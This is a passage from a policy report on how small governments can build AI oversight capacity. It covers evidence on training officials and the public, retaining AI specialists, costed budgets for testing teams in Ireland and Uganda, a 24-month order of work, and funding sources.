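An eight-month experiment measured how more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system responded to ten fake phishing emails (messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link). Employees who had recently completed the compulsory yearly security course were no less likely to click. The hospital had also randomly assigned employees to groups. In some groups, anyone who clicked saw a lesson on phishing, while those in the comparison group saw only an error page. The lessons reduced the average failure rate by just 2 percent. Over half of the training sessions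 ended within ten seconds, so most people can hardly have read the lesson.

People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on the next phishing email, though they may already have been more careful. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, found that this kind of training can leave employees overconfident. These results are evidence against compulsory online AI courses, which have much the same form. They are weaker evidence about training for regulators, who read test reports slowly at a desk, and weaker still about 12-week courses for engineers.

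Better results come from Ghana, where Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, tested a short course that taught civil servants to break problems into simple steps and raise ideas with colleagues. The AEA RCT Registry lists a plan for three two-hour sessions. Between 6 and 18 months later, officials who had trained as individuals were more likely to raise and discuss new ideas, and administrative processes had improved. Training whole divisions together had less effect. The divisions returned to their hierarchical habits and planned expensive reforms of the entire civil service. In an earlier version of the study, Azulai, Rasul and colleagues had found no effect from training teams.

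This is a good reason to send regulators on courses as individuals, preferably with people from other agencies. It isn't a reason to avoid crisis exercises for whole teams, because team members have to practise working together.

An experiment in Pakistan came closest to measuring officials' decisions. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the researchers randomly gave senior officials either an introductory book on cause and effect or a self-help book, and set them written assignments on it. Mehmood (2022), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, reports that the first group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. Their commissioning of randomised trials in policy-making rose by 300 percent. According to *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, the researchers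 also had the officials make a policy decision about deworming, so part of the evidence comes from a set task rather than ordinary office work. Still, the book and assignments evidently changed what officials asked for, and most of what a government wants from a course is for regulators to ask for better evidence about AI products.

No published evidence for the AI courses described here appears to be as convincing. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports productivity gains in two Brazilian government cases after staff took AI courses. In one case, an internal control office in a health department, staff also got an AI tool built for their legal work, so the course's effect is hard to separate from the tool's. The office reported no AI-related problems, but people who have just learned to use a tool may not recognise its mistakes.

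This lack of evidence extends beyond AI. To explain why the Ghanaian experiment was needed, IGC's *Training for productivity* notes that the World Bank has put more than $7.5 billion into training and similar support for civil services.

When a course has more applicants than places, a government can produce better evidence cheaply by drawing lots for the places. Six months later, it can give the same faulty test report to the applicants who got places and those who didn't. A year after the course, someone who doesn't know who attended can compare the AI contracts that each group has signed. The comparison group matters because some tests are easier than others. In the hospital study, some fake emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of people and others fooled more than 30 percent, so using an easier email after a useless lesson could make the lesson look effective.

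### Courses paid for by AI companies

Critics object that courses funded by AI companies teach officials to adopt AI more than to be careful with it. This objection could apply to Apolitical's programme, which is free for public servants and whose supporters include Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation. Its event on using AI tools at work attracted 2,757 registrations, compared with 845 for one on regulating AI and 473 for one on protecting democracy. Apolitical also describes a Kenyan trainer whose students were afraid of losing their jobs to AI. By the end, 40 percent had come to see AI as a way to create jobs and improve services. Apolitical presents this as a success, though some of the students' fears may have been justified.

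Defenders can reply that officials chose those events, and that the introductory course covers risks as well as benefits. Courses without company funding often have the same emphasis. The Philippine Senate's UN course included prompt writing. Dai Bieu Nhan Dan's *Malaysia upskills civil servants in AI tools* reports that Malaysia's digital ministry spent five days teaching 200 civil servants to use AI for summaries, data analysis and meeting notes. Officials use these tools anyway, so teaching them to do so competently prevents some harm.

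The reply is fairly convincing for general staff, because a government can accept a free course for them and add an hour of its own on local failures and when not to use AI. It is much less convincing for regulators and buyers, who will have to judge the funder's products. Even accurate lessons can benefit the company that pays for them if they never discuss how to reject a supplier. Governments should pay for regulators' and buyers' training themselves or find a funder with nothing to sell.

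Philanthropic funders have their own priorities. Open Philanthropy funded the ARENA course to prepare people for technical jobs in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Many of those jobs are with developers and research groups in rich countries, so a ministry that sends its best engineer on such a course could lose that person soon afterwards.

### Keeping the people

Suppose a government trains 20 specialists and a quarter of those remaining leave each year. These figures, like the costs below, are illustrative. After three years, about eight would be left (20 × 0.75³). To stay at 20, the government would have to train five replacements a year. A smaller team is more likely to lose everyone. If three people each have a one-in-four chance of leaving in any year, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that all of them will have left after three years.

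Not all specialists leave for foreign companies. Okolo and Raji list Johannesburg, Kuala Lumpur and Lagos among the emerging centres of AI work, so some of the employers competing for them are in the same city. The table compares four remedies, assuming that a specialist earns $30,000 a year for 220 working days.

| Remedy | Assumed cost | What the government gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
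| Pay supplement | $10,000 per person each year | A full-time specialist who is less likely to leave | Resentment among colleagues, and foreign firms can still pay more |
| Bonded scholarship | $30,000 for a degree | Three years of promised service | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Joint university post | $15,000 a year, half the salary | Half of a specialist's time | Conflicts between publishing and confidentiality |
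| Part-time expert roster | $6,000 a year for 20 days at $300 | Rare skills when needed | No guarantee that anyone is free in an emergency |

Supplements are simple but expensive. Paying them to all 20 specialists would cost $200,000 a year. If they halved the rate of departures, two or three fewer people would leave in the first year, so keeping each one would cost about $80,000. Training a replacement probably costs less, so it makes sense to pay supplements only to the few people whom the team could not replace at a reasonable price.

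A scholarship bond, which requires graduates to repay the money if they leave before an agreed period ends, works only if a suitable job is waiting for them. Even then, a foreign employer may pay off the debt. If everyone stays for the agreed period, a whole group can still become free to leave in the same month, so the government should award a few scholarships every year instead of many at once.

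Joint university posts suit countries with one or two good computer science departments. The specialist keeps an academic career and teaches students who may later join the team. The contract has to specify what the specialist may publish and which institution's work takes priority during an incident.

A roster of experts is cheap over a year but costs more than twice as much per day as a salaried specialist. It works well for teaching or for grading answers in a minority language. UNESCO staffed its course in Bangladesh this way, through a network of experts that brought in teachers from two local universities and a UN innovation lab in Sri Lanka. Experts on a roster often have other clients, so they should declare any who sell AI.

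For a team of three to five, a sensible mix would be one joint university post, a salary supplement for the person who is hardest to replace, and a roster for languages. People who leave can join the roster too. A tester who moves to a local bank can still help the government, and the bank gains someone who can test its chatbot. At least two people should know how to run every test, because the team loses much more when a tester goes abroad and the only instructions for the national language test are on that person's laptop.

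## Informing the public and teaching AI literacy

AI literacy is what members of the public need to know to use AI and judge its output and risks. For example, a pensioner who answers the phone and hears a copy of her grandson's voice asking for money has a minute or two to decide what to do, and trained officials are little help to her then. A public programme can aim at five parts of AI literacy. The tests in the last column are suggestions.

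| Aim | What people should be able to do | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake media | Hang up and call back on a number they already have | Sort staged scam messages from genuine ones |
| AI answers | Compare medical or legal advice with an official source before acting on it | Find two wrong answers among ten |
| Personal data | Keep identity numbers and health records out of a chatbot | Remove the private details from a sample question |
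| Complaints | Save the conversation and name the authority to contact | File a practice report in ten minutes |
| Public decisions | Ask who is responsible for a system and how to appeal | Question an official about a described welfare system |

None of these is a job skill, but many national programmes mainly teach job skills, such as writing prompts or analysing data. In New Zealand, MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* treats poor understanding of AI as a barrier to adoption. It cites a survey in which 97 percent of workers had heard of AI but only 34 percent could clearly explain it, and argues that exposure to AI builds understanding. However, an office worker can become skilled at writing prompts through exposure and still give a scammer her password. Both kinds of teaching can be worth funding, but a government that counts them together won't know how much protection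 its spending has provided.

### Four programmes

In spring 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor opened Elements of AI, a free online course on what AI is, what it can and can't do, and how it affects people's lives. The course first aimed to teach 1 percent of Finns, about 55,000 people, and reached that goal within months. In December 2019 Finland offered it to the European Union, at a cost of €1,679,000, according to The Nomad Today's *Finland to offer EU citizens free online training*.

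The European results were weaker. By May 2021, 244,902 people had enrolled and 15.9 percent of them had finished, according to *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, a release from the Finnish AI research centre FCAI. Enrolments equalled 0.055 percent of the EU's population, against a target of 1 percent. Finland had therefore spent about €7 per enrolment and €43 per completion. Both costs have probably fallen since, because the course stayed open and Elements of AI now has over two million sign-ups worldwide.

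Even in Finland, where the course has been a success, it is unclear how many people finished it. FCAI's release reports that about 2 percent of Finns completed the course, while *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, from Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, reports that slightly more than 2 percent attended it. If Finns dropped out as often as other Europeans, 2 percent attendance would mean that only about 0.3 percent finished.

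Teemu Roos, who developed the course, called it "a civics course in AI", as the Macau Daily Times reported in 2019. But he said in the ministry's release that most people took it to improve their skills for work. The course's public description doesn't mention scams or complaints, and its first version predates ChatGPT by four years. It probably helps most with the second aim in the table, since people who know roughly how AI works have more reason to doubt a fluent answer.

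AI courses can have high completion rates. Nearly all of about 100 women over 50 finished a two-month Finnish-Estonian course on AI for working life, according to the Central Baltic Programme's *FinEstAI Training Programme Achieves Exceptionally High Completion Rate*. They were a small group of volunteers, though, and running a course like that for a million people would cost a ministry more than a website would.

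Estonia is teaching AI literacy through its schools. Its AI Leap programme began in 2025 with all 154 upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. The students get an app built on ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. For example, a student who wants an essay on Greek gods first has to explain what the essay is for. Teachers got training and premium accounts several months before the students got the app. Apolitical's *AI Leap* puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, or about €200 per student including teacher training, with half from the education ministry and half from private partners.

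By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated the app, and just under half of those used it weekly. In May the education minister said about half of the 20,000 were using it, according to Fintechnews Baltic's *Estonia Brings AI into Classrooms* (2026). These national figures hide large gaps between schools. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on 33 interviews with students and teachers in five schools. In some of these schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password. Since September the programme has also covered vocational and basic schools, but basic-school pupils still can't use the app. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, acknowledges in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that these younger pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

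AI Leap focuses more on learning well than on safety, and much of its safety work is in the app and the law rather than in lessons. The supplier is not allowed to train its model on students' chats. Visak explains in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a recent law treats the chats as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. The app is also meant to recognise a student in distress and suggest local services, because advice to call 911 wouldn't help in Estonia, where the emergency number is 112. Other countries could copy these terms even if they can't afford the rest of the programme.

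IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) notes that public literacy can help people protect themselves from AI-generated harms, but its Singaporean example, TechSkills Accelerator, is a government scheme that trains people for technology jobs. The playbook reports that the scheme had trained nearly 18,000 residents and placed them in fields such as AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity, and had "upskilled" 243,000 people in all. It gives no cost or completion rate, and its description of the scheme does not mention protecting the public.

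In Bihar, one of India's poorest states, researchers and a state agency ran a course that was almost entirely about protecting students from misinformation, mainly about health. Students aged 13 to 18 attended four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The Wire's *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation* describes classes of 20 to 24 students in 100 government-run libraries. The course was not a national AI programme, but a country with little money could adapt it because it needs a room and a teacher but no computers.

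### Recognising fake images

Untrained people are often no better than chance at recognising AI-generated images. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reviews several studies. In one, people sorted real and generated faces correctly 48.2 percent of the time, and 59 percent after seeing examples of typical flaws. In a study of 3,002 people in several countries, accuracy on images was slightly below 50 percent. In another, with more than 50,000 participants, it was about 75 percent, so the results depend heavily on which images the researchers choose.

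*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports a smaller benefit from training in a randomised trial with 184 people. After a short online session, the trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the control group. They became better at recognising fakes but worse at recognising real faces, so the training also made them more suspicious.

Training can raise people's scores on a test of spotting fake images yet make them less accurate in daily life, because test sets often contain about as many fakes as real images, while most of what people see is still real. Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the share of fakes people catch from 60 to 70 percent and lowers the share of real images they accept from 80 to 75 percent. On a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy rises from 70 to 72.5 percent, and a ministry that published only this result would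 report a success. But if 50 out of 1,000 images are fake, the trained person catches 5 more fakes and wrongly rejects about 48 more real images, so overall accuracy falls from 79 to about 75 percent.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a brief session led by an expert made analysts more accurate on real images, whereas earlier courses had often just made people more sceptical. The same session may help other people less, because intelligence analysts judge evidence for a living.

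There is some evidence that the skill lasts. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes a retest of 342 people five months after training. Depending on the training and the type of image, average accuracy had changed by between −7.3 points (from 76.3 to 69 percent) and +6.4 points, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant decline. But with 342 people divided among so many comparisons, the retest could easily have missed a moderate decline. The people who came back may also have been the keenest.

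People can remember how to spot AI-generated images long after the method has stopped working. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of research on how people look at such images, finds that detection gets harder as generators leave fewer visible flaws. A poster about strange hands teaches people to trust pictures with normal hands. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) also warns that people trained on images may feel falsely secure about video, audio and text. A pensioner who gets a call in what sounds like her grandson's voice would do better to hang up and call him back, which works however good the imitation is.

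### False news, scams and quizzes

Two experiments in India suggest that the length of a course matters. During the 2019 election, Badrinathan (2020) tested an hour of in-person teaching. Participants learned two ways to verify information and received a flyer of tips, along with corrections to four false political stories. Two weeks later, they were on average no better at identifying misinformation than people who had no lesson. The trial had 1,224 participants, and the lesson backfired among supporters of the ruling party, according to PoliSciData's *Media Literacy Training Backfires for Ruling-Party Supporters in India*.

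The Bihar course gave students six hours instead of one. *Countering Misinformation* covers more than 13,500 students in 583 villages, which the researchers randomly assigned to the course or to English lessons so that both groups spent time in a classroom. Students who took the course became significantly better at telling true information from false, without simply rejecting everything. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that four months later they still had the skill and could apply it to political claims, and that their parents had improved as well.

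The extra hours may not be the only reason for the different results. The students in Bihar were teenagers learning mostly about health, while the earlier lesson was for voters during an election. A country copying the course should probably start with health or money too, and leave politics until people have learned the method.

The common advice to look up claims online may even do harm. The study of intelligence analysts cites earlier work which found that searching online to check false claims could make people believe them more. That is a good reason to give the public a short list of places to check instead, such as the health ministry's helpline.

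The large trial most relevant to scams is the hospital phishing experiment, in which online lessons barely reduced clicks. It tested employees at work, and someone who has just lost money may pay more attention. Still, a government shouldn't assume that online warnings will work better with the public than the lessons did with hospital staff.

Many courses ask participants to rate their own understanding, which is easier than testing it. In *We Are AI* (2025), members of the public rated their understanding before and after a course on responsible AI. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another, but only 30 people answered both times, and most still called their grasp of algorithms fuzzy or moderate. Quiz scores can also mislead. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees in a small robotics programme did much better on quizzes about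 each unit but not significantly better on two separate tests of AI literacy, so they had learned the lessons without clearly becoming more able to use them elsewhere.

### Surveys of worry and trust

A government can learn from surveys what people fear about AI, but not whether they can protect themselves. InternetNZ's *New Zealanders concerned about AI harm and impact on society*, released in 2026, reports on a survey of 1,003 adults in November and December 2025. Four out of five had used AI in the past year. The share who felt they knew a lot or a fair amount about it had risen 6 points to 31 percent, and 52 percent were extremely or very concerned about its impact on society. Harmful content such as deepfakes worried 68 percent, and too little regulation worried 64 percent.

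There is little sign here that people who understand AI better worry less, as officials sometimes hope they will. Among those who felt they knew about AI, 47 percent were more concerned than excited. Scoop's *Concern About AI Remains High Amongst New Zealanders* summarises an earlier InternetNZ survey in which 44 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited. The two groups aren't quite comparable, and the 3-point gap is within the margin of error. The respondents also came from online panels, so the survey leaves out people who aren't online, some of whom may be the easiest to deceive by telephone.

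A second New Zealand survey, of 1,245 adults in March 2026, is more useful for planning. Only 18 percent were very or extremely confident that the law adequately protects their personal information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *2026 annual survey on privacy* (2026). Nearly two-thirds wanted to know more about what businesses and agencies may do with it. The office's *Privacy concerns are no longer niche worries* (2026) reports that 31 percent had high trust in how government agencies handle personal information, and 11 percent had high trust in how overseas businesses do. Among Māori, the figure for government agencies was only 21 percent, so a campaign in the government's name may work least well with the people who have the most reason for concern. An iwi (tribal) radio station might be a better messenger.

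### The cost of changing one person

As an illustration, a campaign that reaches one million people at $0.50 each costs $500,000. If it has a lasting effect on 2% of them, the cost is $25 for each of the 20,000 people affected. This result depends almost entirely on the 2% figure, which is the one campaigns are least likely to measure.

If the campaign is a free online course and only people who finish it can change, the cost per person who changes is much higher. At the 15.9 percent completion rate of Elements of AI, 2 percent of finishers is 3,180 people, at $157 each.

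The training in the trial with 184 people raised accuracy by 2.79 percentage points, which is not the share of people it changed. If all one million people took that training, each would on average judge about 2.8 more images correctly in a test of 100, at a cost of 18 cents per extra correct answer. Nobody in the trial stood to lose money, so the result can't be used to estimate how many frauds the training would prevent.

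A classroom course costs more per person but may still be better value. Six hours of teaching, as in Bihar, would cost $60 a class if each hour cost $10, including preparation and travel. In a class of 22, that is $2.73 a student, and any effect on parents would add no cost. To match the campaign's $25 per person changed, the course would have to change 11 in every 100 students. A statement that the Bihar course had a significant effect doesn't show whether it changed that many, so a ministry that copies the course should decide beforehand what counts as a changed student.

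### Can awareness stand in for an institute?

A finance minister with $500,000 might reasonably prefer the campaign to a testing team. Scammers are calling people now, and an AI safety institute can't stop those calls. A small country's testers would have little influence over a foreign developer anyway, whereas people who check before paying are protected whichever developer's AI the scammer uses. Informed people also do some of an institute's work by reporting incidents, as they did for more than a third of the incidents in the cloud services mentioned earlier.

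Public opinion surveys can also create political pressure. In *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?*, Lensen, Plaut and colleagues interpret New Zealanders' worry as a "clear mandate" for stronger safeguards. A survey can't show that much, since people who want more regulation may disagree about which kind, and they can say they are worried without having to give anything up. But Labour and the Greens both promised an AI office before the November election, which parties are unlikely to do for a subject voters ignore.

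The case against substitution is that individuals can't notice many of the harms. A farmer who is refused a loan can't see that an update to the bank's model caused the refusal. A patient can't compare a chatbot's answers in two languages across 500 prompts, and a parent can't inspect the company that supplies the school. Lensen and colleagues point out that consumers have little say in how companies design and develop these products. In the privacy survey, 66 percent would consider changing providers over poor practices, but people have no alternative to a public body such as the tax office.

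Campaigns can also shift responsibility onto the people and institutions they are meant to help. Once a bank has warned its customers about cloned voices, it can argue against refunding those who were fooled. Schools can face a similar problem. The University of Tartu's ethics centre assessed Estonia's programme for the foundation that runs it and listed 12 risks, including that schools may lack the means and control to meet their legal duties for the app, as AI Leap explains. Training head teachers doesn't give them control over OpenAI. A government can limit the shift by deciding who pays for a loss before it starts telling people to be careful.

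Awareness campaigns depend on testers and can't replace them. Somebody has to find out that a popular chatbot gives wrong medicine doses in the national language before a campaign can warn people, and somebody has to read the reports that the campaign prompts. Two or three people in an existing agency may be enough for both jobs. If a government can afford only one thing this year, a campaign against scams with a staffed complaints line is defensible, as long as ministers don't describe it as oversight of AI.

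### How campaigns go wrong

Most failures are visible to anyone who asks for a few figures besides the number of people reached.

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The course teaches job skills under a safety title | Few or no hours on scams, personal data or complaints |
| People become suspicious of everything | They reject more genuine messages, and callers ask the bank whether its real letters are fake |
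| The lessons are out of date | Scores fall when testers use images or voices from this year's tools |
| People become overconfident | Their confidence rises faster than their accuracy |
| The campaign reaches people who were already careful | Few participants are old, rural or speakers of minority languages |
| Nobody handles the complaints | Reports go up but replies and corrections don't |

The second and fourth problems are easy to miss because a standard before-and-after quiz doesn't measure them. A government can add genuine messages to the quiz and ask people how sure they are of each answer, which costs almost nothing. It should also look at each group's results separately. In the Indian election trial, the average effect was close to zero, which hid the harm to one party's supporters.

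Dependence on a supplier takes longer to show. The Estonian assessment also lists the risks that a price rise will burden the state budget and that an app controlled from outside will convey values that conflict with the country's own. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University on the randomised trial of whether the app helps students learn. The company knows the product best, but it would benefit from a good result. If another country buys such an app, its contract should let the university evaluating it publish an unfavourable result without the supplier's consent, and the ministry should ask each year what the lessons would cost with a different model.

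## Setting a budget, an order of work and tests of progress

A team of three people who test AI models and advise ministers would cost about $150,000 a year in Uganda and $511,000 in Ireland. These totals combine published public-sector pay with assumptions about everything else, so another government can substitute its own figures. The same method gives yearly budgets for a unit of ten people inside a host body and an institute of thirty.

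### Three budgets in two countries

Each team has three kinds of post. A lead is senior enough to call the head of another agency, a tester runs evaluations, and an officer handles incident reports, contracts or training. The desk has one of each. The unit has one lead, five testers and four officers, and the institute has three leads, 17 testers and ten officers.

The Irish salaries are starting points on the pay scales in the Department of Public Expenditure's *Application of 1 June 2026 pay adjustments* (2026): €108,152 for the lead, a principal; €87,510 for the tester, a senior engineer; and €60,029 for a higher executive officer. The table converts them at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro.

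The Observer's *Govt announces new public service salaries* reports monthly pay in Uganda of 12.5 million shillings for a commissioner, 6.5 million for an assistant commissioner and 4.5 million for a principal officer. At the April 2026 exchange rate in KPMG's *Uganda Budget Brief 2026* (2026), these salaries are about $40,400, $21,000 and $14,500 a year. The budget pays testers as much as an assistant commissioner because many graduate professionals in the Ugandan service earn less than $270 a month, which is probably too little to keep anyone who can program.

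Overheads add 56 percent to salaries, a rate derived from a written answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2019). It put the full cost of 40 extra tax officials at about €2.6 million, compared with €1.67 million for salaries alone. UCC, a university in Cork, budgets 11.25 percent for employers' social insurance and 20 percent for pensions, which would leave about 25 of the 56 points for offices, equipment and support staff. The Ugandan budgets also use 56 percent, though the true rate there may differ.

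The other assumptions are:

- **Computing and model use:** $5,000 for the desk, which only pays for access to models, and $50,000 for the unit, which also rents eight processors for 1,500 hours. The institute spends $1 million, mostly on 32 processors that run all year at $3 an hour each.
- **Testing labour:** 425 hours of outside translation and grading per evaluation, as in the earlier example with three models and two languages. An hour costs $42 in Ireland and $9 in Uganda, based on an officer's salary and 1,650 working hours a year. The desk runs one evaluation a year, the unit six and the institute 20.
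- **Training:** 20, 100 or 300 regulators and buyers a year, at $500 each in Ireland and $200 in Uganda.
- **Public information:** 20,000, 100,000 or 400,000 people reached, at 50 cents each.
- **Travel:** three, ten or 40 foreign trips at $3,000.

| Yearly cost, thousands of dollars | Desk, Ireland | Desk, Uganda | Unit, Ireland | Unit, Uganda | Institute, Ireland | Institute, Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
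| Salaries | 294 | 76 | 904 | 203 | 2,774 | 623 |
| Overheads | 165 | 42 | 506 | 114 | 1,554 | 349 |
| Computing and model use | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Testing labour | 18 | 4 | 107 | 23 | 357 | 77 |
| Training | 10 | 4 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| Public information | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Travel | 9 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | **511** | **150** | **1,697** | **490** | **6,155** | **2,429** |

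Salaries are the largest item in every column except the last. Together with overheads, they make up 90 percent of the Irish desk's budget and 79 percent of the Ugandan desk's. In the Ugandan institute, computing costs more than salaries and overheads combined, because renting a processor costs about the same in Kampala as in Dublin, while employing a tester costs about a fifth as much. A lower-income country can therefore afford to hire people for local-language testing long before it can afford large-scale computing.

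The Irish institute's total is probably too low. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the existing institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 percent since 2023. If the Irish institute had to pay its 17 testers 45 percent more than the public scale, its budget would grow by about $1.2 million, including overheads. Even then it would cost far less than the €60 million to €75 million a year that German proposals suggest for a national institute.

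### What each level can do, and what to cut first

The desk can explain a foreign test result to a minister, run one evaluation a year, help a ministry write a contract and keep the national incident log. It can't provide round-the-clock cover, because staffing one seat at all hours takes more than five people (8,760 hours in a year divided by 1,650 working hours per person), so the cybersecurity emergency team has to take urgent reports. If money runs short, the public information budget and two of the three trips should be cut first. That saves $16,000, about 11 percent of the Ugandan budget but 3 percent of the Irish one. A larger cut means losing a person, and the lead is the easiest to replace, because a senior official in the host body can take on that role part-time. Without the tester, the desk could only repeat what developers and foreign institutes report.

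A unit of ten people can test several products a year in more than one language, repeat its tests after major updates and keep working when someone leaves. It should still leave open-ended hacking tests with AI agents to larger institutes. If it has to cut spending, it should first cut public information, which a consumer agency or health ministry can take over, and then rented processors. Paid graders should be among the last cuts, because they cost the Ugandan unit only $23,000 a year and no foreign institute is likely to do their work.

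With thirty people, an institute can build tests for agents, do some research and give a developer a single secure point of contact. It still can't make a foreign developer show it an unreleased model. Reducing its processors from 32 to eight would save about $631,000, which is a quarter of the Ugandan budget and a tenth of the Irish one. Agent tests would then take longer, but the institute wouldn't have to cut any testers.

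### The first 24 months

The desk can start with staff on loan and follow this order. Some of the steps overlap.

| Months | Step | What should exist at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named owner | A two-page mandate and one official's name |
| 1–3 | Incident contact | One address, and a prompt reply to an unannounced test report |
| 2–5 | Stocktake | A list of AI uses and risks, and another of bodies and skills |
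| 6–11 | One evaluation | A one-page report on a system that a ministry uses or wants to buy |
| 9–15 | Training | Twenty regulators and buyers who can find faults in a test report |
| 12–20 | Regional agreement | A shared test with a named contributor in each country |
| 21–24 | Review | A written decision to expand, continue, merge or close |

Appointing an owner comes first because every later step needs someone who can ask other agencies for staff and information. The incident contact should open before the stocktake is complete, because it costs little and the reports will reveal systems that ministries forgot to list. The stocktake then helps the team choose an evaluation that matters to someone.

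Training comes after most of the evaluation so that officials can study a real report about a system they know, as well as the team's mistakes. A regional agreement is also easier to negotiate once the country has a finished test to offer.

Ireland took a similar route when it set up its AI regulation, as Lynch and Davis explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The government gave existing sector regulators their roles in July 2025 and set up the central office that coordinates them later. The bill to create that office had 139 sections and amended four other acts. It became law on 21 July 2026, so waiting for it before assigning any work would have lost a year. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced the office's first chief executive that month in *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The office will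 support enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so it isn't an AI safety institute, but the same order of work would suit one.

Some countries should change the order. If a ministry is about to sign a large contract for an AI system, the team should evaluate that system at once and finish the stocktake later. If an election is a few months away and faked recordings are circulating, the incident contact and public warnings should come before everything except the owner. A country where nobody can run a test has to train one person before the evaluation. If neighbours with the same language are preparing a joint test, joining them can replace the country's own first evaluation. A donor's deadline is a weaker reason to change the order, since meeting it can mean training hundreds of people before the team knows what they need to learn.

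### Who pays

The core government budget is the best source for salaries because the work has no natural end date. Congress sets the American centre's budget every year, and it has stayed at $10 million through two changes of name and several changes of leadership. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that less than 0.5% of Brazil's $4.25 billion national AI plan is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million over several years, though it would still pay for a sizeable unit.

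Yearly budgets don't suit AI testing well, since an important model may come out just after the money has expired. German law partly solves this problem for SPRIND, the government's innovation agency, by letting it carry 30 percent of its yearly federal allocation into the next year. Pralle and colleagues suggest a similar rule for the new institute.

Regulators can also charge the companies they supervise. The US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year to review a new medicine with clinical data. Its fees come with deadlines for reviews, and Congress has to renew them every five years, which it did in 2022 only on the day the old law expired. A bank supervisor could pay for an AI tester from its levy on banks, if the law allows, but the tester would probably have to work on AI used by banks rather than clinics. Charging for each test is riskier,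 as the Pacific aviation office found when its inspection fees fell short.

Development banks and aid agencies have paid for much of the testing in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in development. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Whether test results become public depends on who controls publication. The Inter-American Development Bank published an audit it had commissioned of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's high-risk predictions were right for 68 percent of the men but only 39 percent of the women. An audit of another Latin American country's job-matching system, which held records of more than 25,000 job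 seekers, was never published. A government that accepts such funding should have the right to publish written into the contract before anyone knows the findings.

Donor money can also stop suddenly. From 1984 the US aid agency USAID funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, which gave some ninety countries comparable health data. The US government ended the programme in early 2025, interrupting surveys already under way. The Gates Foundation later paid to finish some of them, but a country can't plan on such help.

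Donor pay creates a further difficulty in Uganda. The Ministry of Finance's *Salary Structure for Externally Funded Projects in Uganda 2026* (2026) starts project managers at 24 million shillings a month and specialists at 12 million. On that scale, salaries for the unit of ten would rise from $203,000 to $329,000. When the project ended, a tester who moved to the ordinary scale would take a 46 percent pay cut, and might well leave instead. The gap was much wider before July 2026, when assistant commissioners earned no more than about 1.7 million shillings a month, according to Pulse Uganda's *FULL LIST* (2026).

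The Ugandan ministry introduced common pay scales partly because projects were competing for the government's own staff. Nsimbi (2026) reports in *Uganda government releases new salary structure* that a manager on one project could earn double what a manager on another received. A donor-funded AI desk could likewise draw staff away from a country's cybersecurity agency. Spending the grant on a test set, a course or equipment would be safer, because these keep some of their value after the grant ends.

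Philanthropic foundations can move faster than governments, and an average grant could pay for a desk. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $73.5 million to 144 organisations, an average of about $510,000 each. That would cover the Irish desk for a year or the Ugandan desk for more than three. But most of the large new funds support policy research, advocacy, journalism and literacy, so a government team that wants to test products may have to argue that its work qualifies. Before hiring anyone, the team should also identify the budget that will pay salaries after the grant ends.

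The most problematic funding comes from AI companies. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that offers grants, credits for using Anthropic's model and technical support to health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that it will fund real services and public datasets, but they worry that many public services will depend on one company's model, judged by that company's own benchmarks, and that nobody knows what will happen when the subsidised access ends. The partnership is too recent to show whether these concerns are justified.

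A testing team has little reason to risk accepting free access. Doing so would save the team at most $5,000 a year, about 3 percent of the Ugandan budget, and would give critics a reason to doubt every favourable result.

### Measures of progress

A team can track a few figures from its first month. The targets below are suggestions for the desk in its second year.

| Measure | What counts | Target | How to catch a false success |
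|---|---|---|---|
| Time to brief a minister on a new model | Working days from release to a page on who uses it locally and what should change | 5 days | Check whether the page only repeats the developer's announcement |
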